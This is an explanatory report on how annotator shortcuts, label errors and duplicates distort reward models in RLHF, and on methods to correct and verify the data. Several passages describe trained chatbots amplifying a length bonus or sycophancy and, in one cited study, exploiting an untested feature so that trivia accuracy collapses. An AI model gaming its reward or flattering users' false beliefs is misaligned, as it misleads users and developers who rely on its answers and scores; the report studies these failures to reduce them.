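With *b* = 0.2, the longer of two equally good responses gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.60 of the labels. To fit that figure, the reward model must score the longer response log(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41 higher, although its only advantage is length. A shorter response needs the support of more than 62.5 percent of careful annotators to get a majority of the labels, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

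The shortcut does this with few wrong labels, so the number of wrong labels is a poor guide to the damage. If the longer response would have won half of the pairs anyway, the shortcut changes only 10 percent of the labels. Flipping 10 percent at random would lower a preference of 0.80 to 0.74 and leave ties at 0.50.

### Training a chatbot on the scores

When a developer trains a chatbot to earn high scores, it usually adds a penalty, with strength λ, for moving away from the starting model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the standard result that, in the ideal outcome of this training, an artifact that adds Δ*r* to the score gap between two responses multiplies the odds of producing the response it favors over the other by exp(Δ*r*/λ). The table shows the effect of the 0.41 length bonus on a chatbot that would otherwise give long and short answers equally often.

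| Penalty λ | Odds of a long answer multiplied by | Share of long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |

At λ = 1, the chatbot reproduces the annotators' 60 percent. With weaker penalties it goes far beyond anything they expressed.

The developer can roughly correct for random errors by lowering λ, which makes the chatbot optimize harder. If the errors shrink the reward gap between two answers from 1.39 to 0.75, lowering λ by 46 percent restores the original odds for that pair. Other gaps shrink by different amounts, so the same change won't correct them exactly, but optimizing harder still moves the chatbot toward better answers. With the length bonus, optimizing harder also makes the answers longer.

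Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Under light optimization, a behavior becomes more common if the starting model's answers that display it score higher on average than its other answers. Under heavy optimization, a few answers with extreme scores can determine whether it becomes more or less common. The effect also depends on variation in the starting model's answers, so a chatbot that almost never agrees with false beliefs has little sycophancy to amplify.

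Their experiment used public reward models and factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each prompt, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. They then tried best-of-*N* selection, which draws *N* answers from a chatbot and keeps the highest-scoring one. As *N* grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

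That is good evidence for the amplification, but it doesn't show why the annotators behind those reward models favored agreement. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF dramatically amplified a slight length skew in the preference data. Best-of-*N* selection can also amplify a very small bonus for length. If four answers would otherwise score equally, and each is as likely to be long as short, it picks a long one 94 percent of the time.

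### Many labels from few people

An annotator's habits run through all of her labels, so a thousand labels from her carry less information than one label each from a thousand people. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for this loss, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply to groups of annotators who share working conditions. It works equally well for the labels of a single person. If each annotator supplies *m* labels and the correlation between two labels by the same person is ρ, the effective sample size is

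number of labels / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If 20 annotators each provide 1,750 labels, roughly the concentration in Anthropic's helpfulness data, their 35,000 labels carry as much information as about 1,900 independent labels when ρ = 0.01, and about 400 when ρ = 0.05. Collecting more labels from the same people hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of annotators divided by ρ, which is 2,000 in the first case and 400 in the second.

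These values of ρ are invented, and nobody has measured the correlation directly for preference labels. The formula also applies to estimates of something the whole dataset shares, such as how much people like long answers. The loss is much smaller for questions on which annotators have no personal habits. Concentration also doesn't always matter in practice. When Ghafouri and colleagues weighted annotators equally instead of pairs, the average inconsistency in each of their categories changed by less than one point.

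Having a few people write much of the data can also make a model look better than it is. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examines three datasets of language questions written by crowdworkers. Researchers normally set aside random questions for testing, so the same writers appear in both the training and test data. Geva and colleagues instead tested models on questions by writers who were absent from the training data. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions by 84 people, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points in all five tests on groups of people who had each written a small share of the questions. Results were mixed in the other two datasets, and in the largest, with 380 writers, accuracy never fell by more than five points.

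To test whether the unfamiliar writers had just asked harder questions, the researchers moved some of a prolific writer's questions into the training data while keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in the two smaller datasets, so the model had mostly lacked exposure to the writer's style. *What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020) found a similar pattern in questions about videos, where accuracy fell in nine of ten splits that used different annotators for training and testing.

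Preference annotators mostly choose between texts instead of writing them, so a model has less of their style to recognize. But in chat projects they also write the prompts, and attacks built from a template are very easy to recognize. If one person supplies 1.6 percent of a red-teaming dataset, a random split puts her templates and her way of choosing in both the training and test sets.

### Duplicates in the test set

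Near-duplicate prompts inflate a reward model's measured accuracy when they appear in both the training and test sets. Suppose a model is right on 65 percent of new pairs but on 95 percent of pairs whose near-duplicates it trained on. If a fifth of the test pairs have near-duplicates in the training set, its measured accuracy is 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 95 = 71 percent, which is six points above its accuracy on new pairs because of memorization.

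*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a severe version of this problem in language models generally. Given a few examples from a benchmark, some public base models wrote out other test questions and their answers. The paper proposes recomputing scores with every leaked example marked wrong. In the example above, that would give 52 percent, which is very pessimistic because the model would have got many of those pairs right without help. Dropping the twins gives 65 percent, which is the figure a developer wants to know.

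Overlap is common in preference data too. Lambert reports that the team behind the open model Tülu 3 found prompts from popular evaluations in popular open training sets. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for prompts that share long word sequences with RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. They found 5,402 in their own collection of about 80,000 pairs and 15,349 in a popular collection of about 700,000.

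They then removed most of the overlapping prompts and retrained. Accuracy rose from 92.5 to 93.1 percent for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 percent for the larger one. So the overlap hadn't inflated these scores, perhaps because seeing the same prompt with different responses doesn't reveal which of the benchmark's responses should win. The researchers suspect that many of the removed pairs conflicted with the benchmark's preferences. A language model had generated most of the overlapping prompts, so the result may not apply to prompts that an annotator writes from templates, because the same person also judges the responses by the same habits.

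*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models mostly on unseen human prompts, and models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The drop is not a clean measure of how inflated the original scores were, because the new test is also harder. The model must pick the best of four responses instead of two, so guessing earns 25 percent instead of 50.

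### How many labels in HH-RLHF are wrong

Researchers have looked for errors most often in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge about 76,000 of the dataset's training pairs four times each.

| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agreed with the human label | 51,714 | 67.8% |
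| GPT-4 preferred the other response | 20,938 | 27.5% |
| GPT-4 split two to two | 2,368 | 3.1% |
| The chosen response was toxic | 634 | 0.8% |
| Both responses were identical | 548 | 0.7% |
| One response was empty | 54 | 0.1% |

The identical pairs are the only indisputable errors here, and they have no effect on training because identical responses always get identical scores. The 27.5 percent measures disagreement with GPT-4, which isn't the same as error. The researchers told GPT-4 to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas Anthropic's workers judged them in separate conversations. The published instructions also list the human's choice first, so any bias GPT-4 had toward one position would have shifted the count.

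Later estimates vary widely. *RLTHF* (2025) found that 25 percent of the labels did not match a reward model's predictions, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise at 39 percent. For *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wu had 50 people on Prolific rejudge pairs from the dataset, and they disagreed with the original labels 44 percent of the time.

Two people can disagree more often than each is wrong, because a mistake by either one can cause a disagreement. If both make independent mistakes on a quarter of clear-cut pairs, they disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5 percent of them. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their workers at almost exactly this rate, though differences in taste could produce the same figure.

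Some of the errors do look systematic. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports a survey in which people reviewed labels from two datasets, one used to study length bias and the other sycophancy. In random samples of 100 pairs from each, they judged 13 of the length-bias labels and 33 of the sycophancy labels wrong. Among the 100 labels in each dataset that a statistical method had flagged as most likely to reflect the bias, they judged 47 and 55 wrong, respectively. None of these studies can show whether a worker was hurrying to finish a paid set.

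### Experiments that change the labels

Researchers usually measure the effect of label errors by introducing them deliberately. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to swap the chosen and rejected responses in a fixed share of pairs selected at random.

Wu did this with all 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and two small models, DeBERTa and Gemma. Swapping 10 percent of labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by only 0.9 points, and accuracy stayed above 61 percent with 30 percent swapped. But the average score gap halved with 16 percent of labels swapped for DeBERTa and 33 percent for Gemma. The formula for random errors predicts that the gap will halve somewhere between 15 percent (for preferences of 0.95) and 25 percent (for near-ties). DeBERTa falls within that range, and Gemma held up better than the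 formula predicts.

Wu also used the damaged DeBERTa models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. With half of the labels swapped, the models' picks were no better than random. The scores they assigned still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how labeling errors affect the finished chatbot. They trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, using summaries of Reddit posts and Anthropic's helpfulness data. A larger model supplied the correct labels and judged the results. When fewer than 30 percent of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the chatbot's win rate against its starting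 version by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45 percent of labels were wrong.

| Experiment | Label errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wu | 10% swapped | Accuracy down 0.9 points |
| Wu | 50% swapped | No gain from selecting answers by score |
| Gao and colleagues | Under 30% wrong | Less than 10 points of win rate lost per 10 points of error |
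| Gao and colleagues | Over 40% wrong | 20 to 30 points lost per 10 points of error |

*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) compared chatbots trained by reinforcement learning on a clean and a noisy reward model. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the win rate was 74.3 percent with the clean model and 48.7 percent with the noisy one. With the noisy model, quality as scored by a separate reward model began to fall late in training.

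Correcting suspected errors also helps. When *RLTHF* reversed the labels that conflicted with its reward model's predictions, a chatbot trained on the revised labels improved more than one trained on the originals. In *Elephant in the Room*, chatbots trained on the cleaned data scored higher on harmlessness and helpfulness with both base models tested. An AI judge had corrected that data and another reward model scored the chatbots, so part of the gain could come from a closer match to AI judges' preferences.

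### How well the injected errors match real ones

Random swaps imitate an annotator who clicks without looking fairly well, but they poorly imitate one who reads the easy pairs and guesses on the long ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) argues that the chance of an error depends on the content of a pair, and *Optimal Transport* also predicts more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. A few experiments vary the chance of an error from pair to pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) made errors more likely when two responses were close in quality, at overall rates from 5 to 38 percent, and found that standard reward models got worse as the rate rose.

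Wu swapped the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps. This nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. If quotas make people careless on close comparisons, experiments that swap labels at random could understate the harm. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, and an annotator who guesses gets about half of them right, so guessing on the same pairs should do considerably less damage.

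Gao and colleagues found similar harm from random reversals, reversals concentrated on close pairs, and random disturbances to the quality scores. None of these errors favored a particular feature of the answers, so the finding doesn't show that only the error rate matters when annotators share a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer.

The closest evidence on hurried work comes from reading comprehension. *Cascading Biases* (2022) trained models on questions written by the annotators most prone to shortcuts. Models trained on questions from the fastest third of annotators were 84.3 percent accurate on other people's questions, compared with 87.4 percent for models trained on the same number of questions from random annotators. The training set had only a few hundred questions, and people who write quickly may differ in other ways, so this result is suggestive at best. Nobody appears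 to have trained reward models on preference labels collected with and without a quota.

### Whether more data and regularization absorb the errors

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) conclude in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that a reward model's performance holds up until 30 to 40 percent of its labels are wrong. They swapped labels at random in four public datasets and trained models of up to seven billion parameters on them. With 30 percent of labels swapped, most models kept more than 90 percent of their best accuracy. The predicted probabilities moved toward one half, as the formula for random errors implies, but most stayed on the correct side of it.

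The worst result was on HH-RLHF, where a seven-billion-parameter model kept only 79 percent of its best accuracy. If its best accuracy was 70 percent, it would have fallen to about 55 percent, not far above guessing.

The optimistic view is therefore largely right for random errors, but they increase the number of labels a developer needs. When opinion is nearly even and *e* = 0.2, each label carries only 36 percent as much information as a careful one, by the same calculation as for piece rates, so the developer needs about 2.8 times as many. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found a gradual decline. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3 percent to 80.4 percent with a quarter of the labels randomized, and to 75.7 percent with half. It fell least on safety questions and more on reasoning and difficult chat questions.

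Measured accuracy can understate the loss, because the test labels contain errors too. If a quarter of them are randomly wrong, a reward model that is right 90 percent of the time will score only 70 percent, and a true decline of two points will show up as one point. The true decline behind Wu's 0.9-point drop may therefore have been nearer to two points.

Random labeling errors may also produce a systematic bias in the reward model. In Wu's DeBERTa models, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 percent swapped. Wu suggests that the models relied more on surface features as the labels became less reliable. If so, even honest guessing by annotators can strengthen a length bias already in the data.

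Regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its data too closely, has a weaker record. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't protect against errors and sometimes made the chatbot worse, while dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, was clearly harmful. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a 2026 paper on training with checkable answers instead of preferences, likewise found no safe level of error. In its tests, performance fell when 20 to 30 percent of answers were wrong, and improved algorithms didn't make up for the loss.

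More labels don't correct a shortcut that annotators share, such as favoring longer answers. Regularization wouldn't be expected to remove it either, because length is simple to learn and helps predict labels throughout the dataset. A stronger penalty during chatbot training limits how far the chatbot exploits the length bonus, but it also limits real improvements.

Ordinary testing won't reveal the problem, because the test labels usually come from the same annotators. If they choose the longer response in 60 percent of the pairs that careful people would call ties, a model that always picks the longer response would match 60 percent of the labels on those pairs. An unbiased model would match only 50 percent, so the biased model would look better to the developer.

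## Correcting the data and checking the correction

A developer who finds traces of a quota or deadline in a dataset can clean the data, change how the reward model learns from it, or pay to have some of it labeled again. The first six remedies below are ordered roughly from fewest assumptions to most, and the last assumes little but costs the most.

| Remedy | What the developer has to assume |
|---|---|
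| Remove near-duplicates | Copies add little information |
| Cap or down-weight heavy contributors | One person's labels share her habits |
| Drop labels made in a hurry or just short of a quota | Those conditions made the labels worse |
| Weight labels by estimated reliability | Each pair has a right answer that most annotators lean toward |
| Fit annotator, position or length effects | The effect has a known form and can be told apart from quality |
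| Use a loss that allows for reversed labels | Errors occur at a known rate and in both directions |
| Collect the doubtful labels again under different pay | The new annotators work more carefully |

### Duplicates and heavy contributors

The simplest way to handle near-duplicate attacks is to keep one from each group and delete the rest. A gentler method is to weight them. If 26 attacks differ only in one letter, each can get a weight of 1/26, so that the group counts as one attack but training still uses all 26 choices between replies. Some groups are deliberate experiments, so the developer should look at the largest ones before applying either method.

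A cap on labels per person can discard a lot of data. In Anthropic's red-teaming project, about 50 people produced 80 percent of the 38,961 attacks. If each of them produced more than 200, a cap of 200 would remove 54 percent of the dataset, and their attacks would still make up 56 percent of what remained.

Weighting the labels can do better without deleting any. The reasoning behind Kish's formula gives each label from a person who supplied *m* labels a weight of 1 / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two labels by the same person. With ρ = 0.05, a label from someone with 620 labels gets a weight of 0.03, and one from someone with 28 gets 0.43. The busy 50 would then have about 23 percent of the total weight. But the developer has to estimate ρ, and the weights reduce a gifted attacker's influence as much as a careless one's.

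### Labels made under suspect conditions

Suppose an audit shows that people favor the longer response in their last five tasks before a bonus. The developer can drop all labels from those tasks. It shouldn't drop only the labels that favor the longer response, because the labels left from those tasks would all favor the shorter one.

Dropping fast labels is riskier because many of them may come from easy pairs. The developer can check for this where several people labeled the same pairs. If annotators agree on 90 percent of the dropped pairs and 70 percent of the others, dropping fast labels is probably removing easy pairs.

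Annotators' confidence is another possible criterion for dropping labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* tested this on MultiPref, whose annotators recorded how confident they were. Dropping the least confident labels raised a chatbot's win rate from 43.7 to 45.2 percent on one test but lowered it from 39.5 to 38.7 percent on another.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

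When several annotators have labeled the same pairs, a developer can estimate how reliable each annotator is without an answer key. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) explains that the method infers the true labels and the annotators' reliability together. Every item has a hidden true answer, and every annotator has a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often she gives each possible answer for each true answer. Here is an invented example with three annotators.

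| Annotator | Picks the longer response when it is better | Picks the longer response when the shorter one is better |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 10% |
| Ben | 70% | 30% |
| Cal | 95% | 90% |

Suppose Ana picks the shorter response in a pair, and Ben and Cal pick the longer one. A majority vote would favor the longer response. The Dawid–Skene model starts from even odds and multiplies the chances of the three choices under each possible truth:

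- longer response better: 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.033
- shorter response better: 0.5 × 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.122

The second number is 79 percent of the total, so the shorter response is probably better. Cal's vote hardly matters, because he picks the longer response almost regardless of which is better.

Nobody knows the percentages in the table at the start, so the method begins with a guess, often the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps. It first calculates the probability of each answer for every pair, as above, then uses those probabilities to update the confusion matrices and the starting odds. Suppose that over 100 pairs, the probabilities that the shorter response is better add up to 40, and the pairs where Cal picked the longer response account for 36 of the 40. His new rate of picking the longer response when the shorter one is better is 36/40, or 90 percent.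 The starting odds become 40 to 60, and if the rest of the table stays the same, the probability for the disputed pair drops from 79 to 71 percent. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

The method fails when most annotators share a shortcut. If Ana is careful but the other two always pick the longer response, the longer response wins the majority vote in every pair. The method starts from those votes, so it gives the other two perfect scores and counts Ana's choices of shorter responses as mistakes.

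It also needs more than one worker to label the same pair. This usually doesn't happen in a project like Anthropic's, because each worker judges replies in her own conversation.

A deeper problem is that preferences often have no single right answer. Suppose a fifth of annotators prefer blunt responses, and bluntness decides a quarter of the pairs. The model treats the majority's preference as correct, so these annotators might match it on 75 percent of pairs while the others match it on 95 percent. If an annotator's errors are equally common in both directions, the model weights her vote by the natural log of her odds of being right. This weight is 1.10 for the first group and 2.94 for the second, so a careful annotator who prefers bluntness has little more than a third of the influence of one who shares the majority's preference.

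*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment* acknowledges that its hidden "true preference" is a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer. The researchers added ties as a third possible answer, estimated reliability in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. They then trained chatbots by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. With MultiPref, one chatbot's length-adjusted win rate rose from 35.6 to 38.3 percent, compared with 35.8 percent without the reliability estimates. With a stronger starting model, the gain was about one point, and results on a second test got slightly worse.

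Some of the improvement may have come from discarding disputed pairs. The reliability estimates raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12 to 29 percent, and the researchers excluded ties from training. HelpSteer2 has no annotator identifiers, so they treated each position in the list of labels as a separate annotator, and the adjusted win rate still rose from 28.8 to 31.8 percent. They argue that scoring habits differ by position, but a gain obtained without real identities is weak evidence that the method identified the reliable annotators.

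Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting annotators by consistency instead. They would multiply each annotator's part of the training loss by a reliability score, based on whether she gives the same answer when an item is repeated, reworded or shown in another order. The score could be the average of her results or the lowest one, so someone with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would get a weight of 0.7 using the average and 0.3 using the lowest. This method doesn't penalize an unusual but consistent preference, but it also gives full weight to someone who always picks the longer response.

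### Terms that the developer removes before scoring

A reward model can also attribute part of each choice to something other than quality. For screen position, the probability that annotator *a* picks response A becomes

σ( *r*(A) − *r*(B) + β*ₐx* ),

where *x* is 1 if A appeared first and −1 if it appeared second, and β*ₐ* measures how strongly the first position attracts her. Training estimates β*ₐ* and the scores together, and the developer then scores new responses with *r* alone. For the annotator who chose the first response in 62 of 80 pairs, β*ₐ* would be about 1.24 if the responses were equally good.

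*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) fits one position term for all comparisons and keeps it out of the scores. With many annotators, separate terms are safer, because some annotators can favor the left option and others the right. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) lists position-biased annotators in a project that ranked universities. One chose the left option 148 times and never the right, while another chose left 20 times and right 70 times. To avoid mistaking random variation for a habit, *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) assumes that the term is zero for most annotators. If the software shuffled the responses, a position term mainly helps the developer get more information from the labels.

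Annotators also differ in how sharply they distinguish good responses from bad ones. In their paper on gold questions, Liu and colleagues describe a model that multiplies the difference between the responses' scores by a number for each annotator, from 1 for an ideal annotator to 0 for one who chooses at random. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) fits an offset and a slope for each clinician who rated answers to mental health questions. The answer that the question's writer preferred always ranked among the top three of five with these terms, but sometimes ranked lower without them. The researchers note that this isn't an ideal measure.

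Length is harder to separate. If all annotators lean toward longer responses, the labels can't show whether they value the extra detail or are taking a shortcut, so the model could put the effect in *r* or in a length term. The developer needs a comparison, and the work rules can supply one. The probability of picking A could be

σ( *r*(A) − *r*(B) + λ*hL* ),

where *L* is 1 if A is longer and −1 if it is shorter, and *h* is 1 for hurried labels and 0 for the rest. Suppose that among equally good responses, annotators pick the longer one 75 percent of the time when hurried and 55 percent otherwise. The log odds are 1.10 and 0.20, so λ is 0.90. The developer removes that part and keeps the 0.20 that people show when they aren't rushing. This works only if the hurried and unhurried labels cover similar pairs.

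*ODIN* (2024) removes the whole association with length. It trains a reward model with two outputs whose sum must predict the annotators' choices. Extra loss terms push one output to follow length and the other to be unrelated to it. The developer discards the length output before training the chatbot. In the test data, annotators had preferred the longer response in 66 percent of pairs.

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
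|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between score and length | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when annotators chose the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when annotators chose the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The small loss of overall accuracy is no reason to reject the method, since the test labels were also biased toward longer responses. Eight students who compared chatbots with similar average response lengths also preferred those trained with ODIN. But careful people may like some of the detail that makes a response longer, and a model whose scores don't correlate with length can't reward that detail on average.

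Developers can also adjust a finished reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) compares its own method with two others that do this. One subtracts 0.001 points per character, so a response 410 characters longer than another loses 0.41 more points. The other estimates the typical score at each length and subtracts the part that depends only on length.

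Another approach is to add training pairs whose correct result is a tie, such as an answer and a padded copy that people consider equally good. The loss for a tie is the average of the losses for the two possible labels, and is lowest when both answers get the same score. Earlier methods generated many such pairs, whereas *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects a limited number by how much each should reduce the model's reliance on the unwanted feature.

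### A loss that allows for reversed labels

If errors reverse a known share ε of labels at random, a developer can correct the loss without knowing which labels are wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose

corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) × ℓ(recorded) − ε × ℓ(reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε),

where ℓ(recorded) is the ordinary loss for the label in the dataset and ℓ(reversed) is the loss for the opposite label.

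To see why it works, take a pair whose correct label has a loss of *a* and whose wrong label has a loss of *b*. The dataset contains the correct label with probability 1 − ε and the wrong one with probability ε. On average, the top of the fraction is

(1 − ε) × [(1 − ε)*a* − ε*b*] + ε × [(1 − ε)*b* − ε*a*] = (1 − 2ε)*a*.

The terms with *b* cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves *a*, the loss from the correct label. Suppose the model scores the better response two points higher, so that *a* is 0.13 and *b* is 2.13. With ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.54 for a correct label and 2.79 for a reversed one. Their weighted average, 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79, is about 0.13, which equals *a*.

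A popular alternative, label smoothing, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. When reversed labels make a true preference of 80 percent look like 68 percent, the corrected loss returns the model's estimate to 80 percent, but smoothing with ε = 0.2 lowers it to 61 percent. Smoothing makes the model's predictions less confident, which can reduce the effect of individual errors, but it doesn't correct those errors.

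Chowdhury and colleagues reversed 40 percent of the labels on pairs of movie reviews and trained a model to write positive reviews. With the ordinary reward-model loss, the model's average score was 0.78 out of 1. Smoothing raised it to 0.87 and the corrected loss to 0.94, compared with 0.99 for clean data. They also tried the correction on Anthropic's data using DPO. The corrected loss improved one chatbot's win rate by 51 percent over its starting version, compared with 46 percent for the ordinary loss and 39 percent for smoothing.

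The formula is accurate only if ε is correct. If errors reverse only 10 percent of labels and the developer assumes 20 percent, a true preference of 80 percent comes out as 90 percent. The loss also has no lower limit. If a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the model widens the score gap, so a large model may become far too confident.

A single error rate is unrealistic if people guess more on long pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates a separate rate for each pair from the responses' lengths, how predictable their text is, and how far apart the model's scores are. The researchers reversed 40 percent of the labels in UltraFeedback, a set of AI-labeled pairs. A small model trained on this data with the new method judged 70.8 percent of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9 percent for ordinary DPO and 47.7 percent for Chowdhury and colleagues' loss. The test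 favored the new method because the researchers chose which labels to reverse using the same kind of formula that the method fits.

Neither loss can correct a shared preference for longer responses. The single-rate loss assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. The pair-by-pair loss uses only the size of the length difference, so it treats a wrongly chosen long response the same as a wrongly chosen short one.

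### Comparisons of cleaning methods

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods across four preference datasets, the broadest comparison so far. They trained chatbots on the original and cleaned data and scored the chatbots' answers with a reward model that wasn't used in the cleaning. The best method overall removed a pair if more than half of six public reward models disagreed with its label.

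| Dataset | No cleaning | Vote, remove pair | Vote, reverse label | GPT-4o judge, remove pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.19 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6.93 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.66 |

Removing suspect pairs usually worked better than reversing their labels. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had flagged and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Some of the labels were correct, so reversing them created errors. When GPT-4o judged Anthropic's data, reversing the labels it disagreed with gave an average score of 5.77, lower than with no cleaning. This is a reason for caution about the cleaned dataset from *Elephant in the Room*, for which Liu and colleagues kept the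 pairs where GPT-4 disagreed with the original label and replaced that label with GPT-4's choice.

Yeh and Li estimate that removing 20 to 30 percent of the data works best, but their results vary a lot. One method removes the pairs with the smallest score gap between the chosen and rejected responses. On Anthropic's data, it did best at 30 percent. On UltraFeedback, removing 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent lowered the average score from 4.11 to 3.99, 3.89, 3.84 and 3.73 respectively. The vote also did less well with other starting models. It raised the average score in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset and lowered it in five.

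Nobody knows which labels are wrong, so the benchmark measures the finished chatbot and doesn't show how many good labels each method removes. If the voting models and the scoring model all favor long answers, the vote can remove people's choices of shorter ones, and the resulting chatbot will score higher. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) cites research in which groups of reward models reduced this kind of exploitation but didn't eliminate it, because the models often made the same errors. None of the four datasets has a known quota, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how well these methods remove the effects of quotas.

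### Minority opinions and hard cases

Critics worry that cleaning removes unpopular opinions and difficult pairs, and they are largely right about methods based on agreement. Suppose careful people prefer response A to response B by 70 to 30. If a vote removes half of the labels for B, the recorded split is 70 to 15, or 82 percent for A, and the score gap grows from 0.85 to 1.54. A still ranks higher, but the chatbot will produce B-like answers much less often than people's preferences justify. Methods that remove the pairs with the smallest score gaps also discard many close cases.

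As with entry tests, the harm from removing dissenting labels after collection depends on what the labels are for. Coyne treats Anthropic's 2022 project as a study of what people find helpful, so removing those labels would defeat the project's purpose.

Rules based on working conditions are safer because they don't depend on which response the annotator chose. Working conditions can also help distinguish opinions from shortcuts. A person who likes blunt answers should still like them after she has earned her bonus, while a habit caused by the quota should fade. The developer should keep a minority preference if it persists in unhurried labels and among annotators paid by the hour. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly propose treating inconsistent answers as artifacts and steady differences between people as preferences, but this approach has the same limits as the consistency checks described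 earlier.

A model can also represent disagreement among annotators instead of deleting it. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank* estimates a common score for each item, plus personal deviations for the few annotators whose judgments the common scores don't fit well. The developer can then decide openly whether to use only the common scores.

### Checking that the correction worked

To check the correction, a developer needs test labels that don't share the original problem. It can take a random sample of pairs, pay people by the hour to label them without a quota or tight deadline, and compare the old and corrected reward models on those labels. If the two models disagree on 15 percent of pairs, the developer needs about 1,300 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-percentage-point improvement in accuracy. At ten minutes per pair and $15 an hour, the labels cost $3,250.

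The developer should also run the correction on data collected without the quota. If a method removes 25 percent of the quota data and 22 percent of the hourly data, most of what it removes is not an effect of the quota. The developer can also train a comparison model after deleting the same number of pairs at random.

An overall average can hide harm to a minority. Suppose that after a correction, agreement with the reward model rises from 71 to 76 percent among four-fifths of the test annotators and falls from 67 to 59 percent among the rest. The average rises from 70.2 to 72.6 percent, although the model has become worse for one person in five. The developer should therefore report agreement before and after the correction for each group it can identify, such as people who prefer blunt answers or annotators from different countries.

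A more direct way to test the correction is to score pairs of answers that differ only in the artifact. For length, the developer can pad an answer without adding information. If careful people judge the two versions equally good, the model should give them nearly equal scores. An artifact that added 0.41 points before the correction should add about zero afterward, and a higher score for the shorter version suggests overcorrection.

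Passing these tests isn't enough, because a chatbot can learn to exploit a feature that nobody tested. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, researchers trained a small chatbot with a penalty for length. Its average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. But its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have missed the damage.

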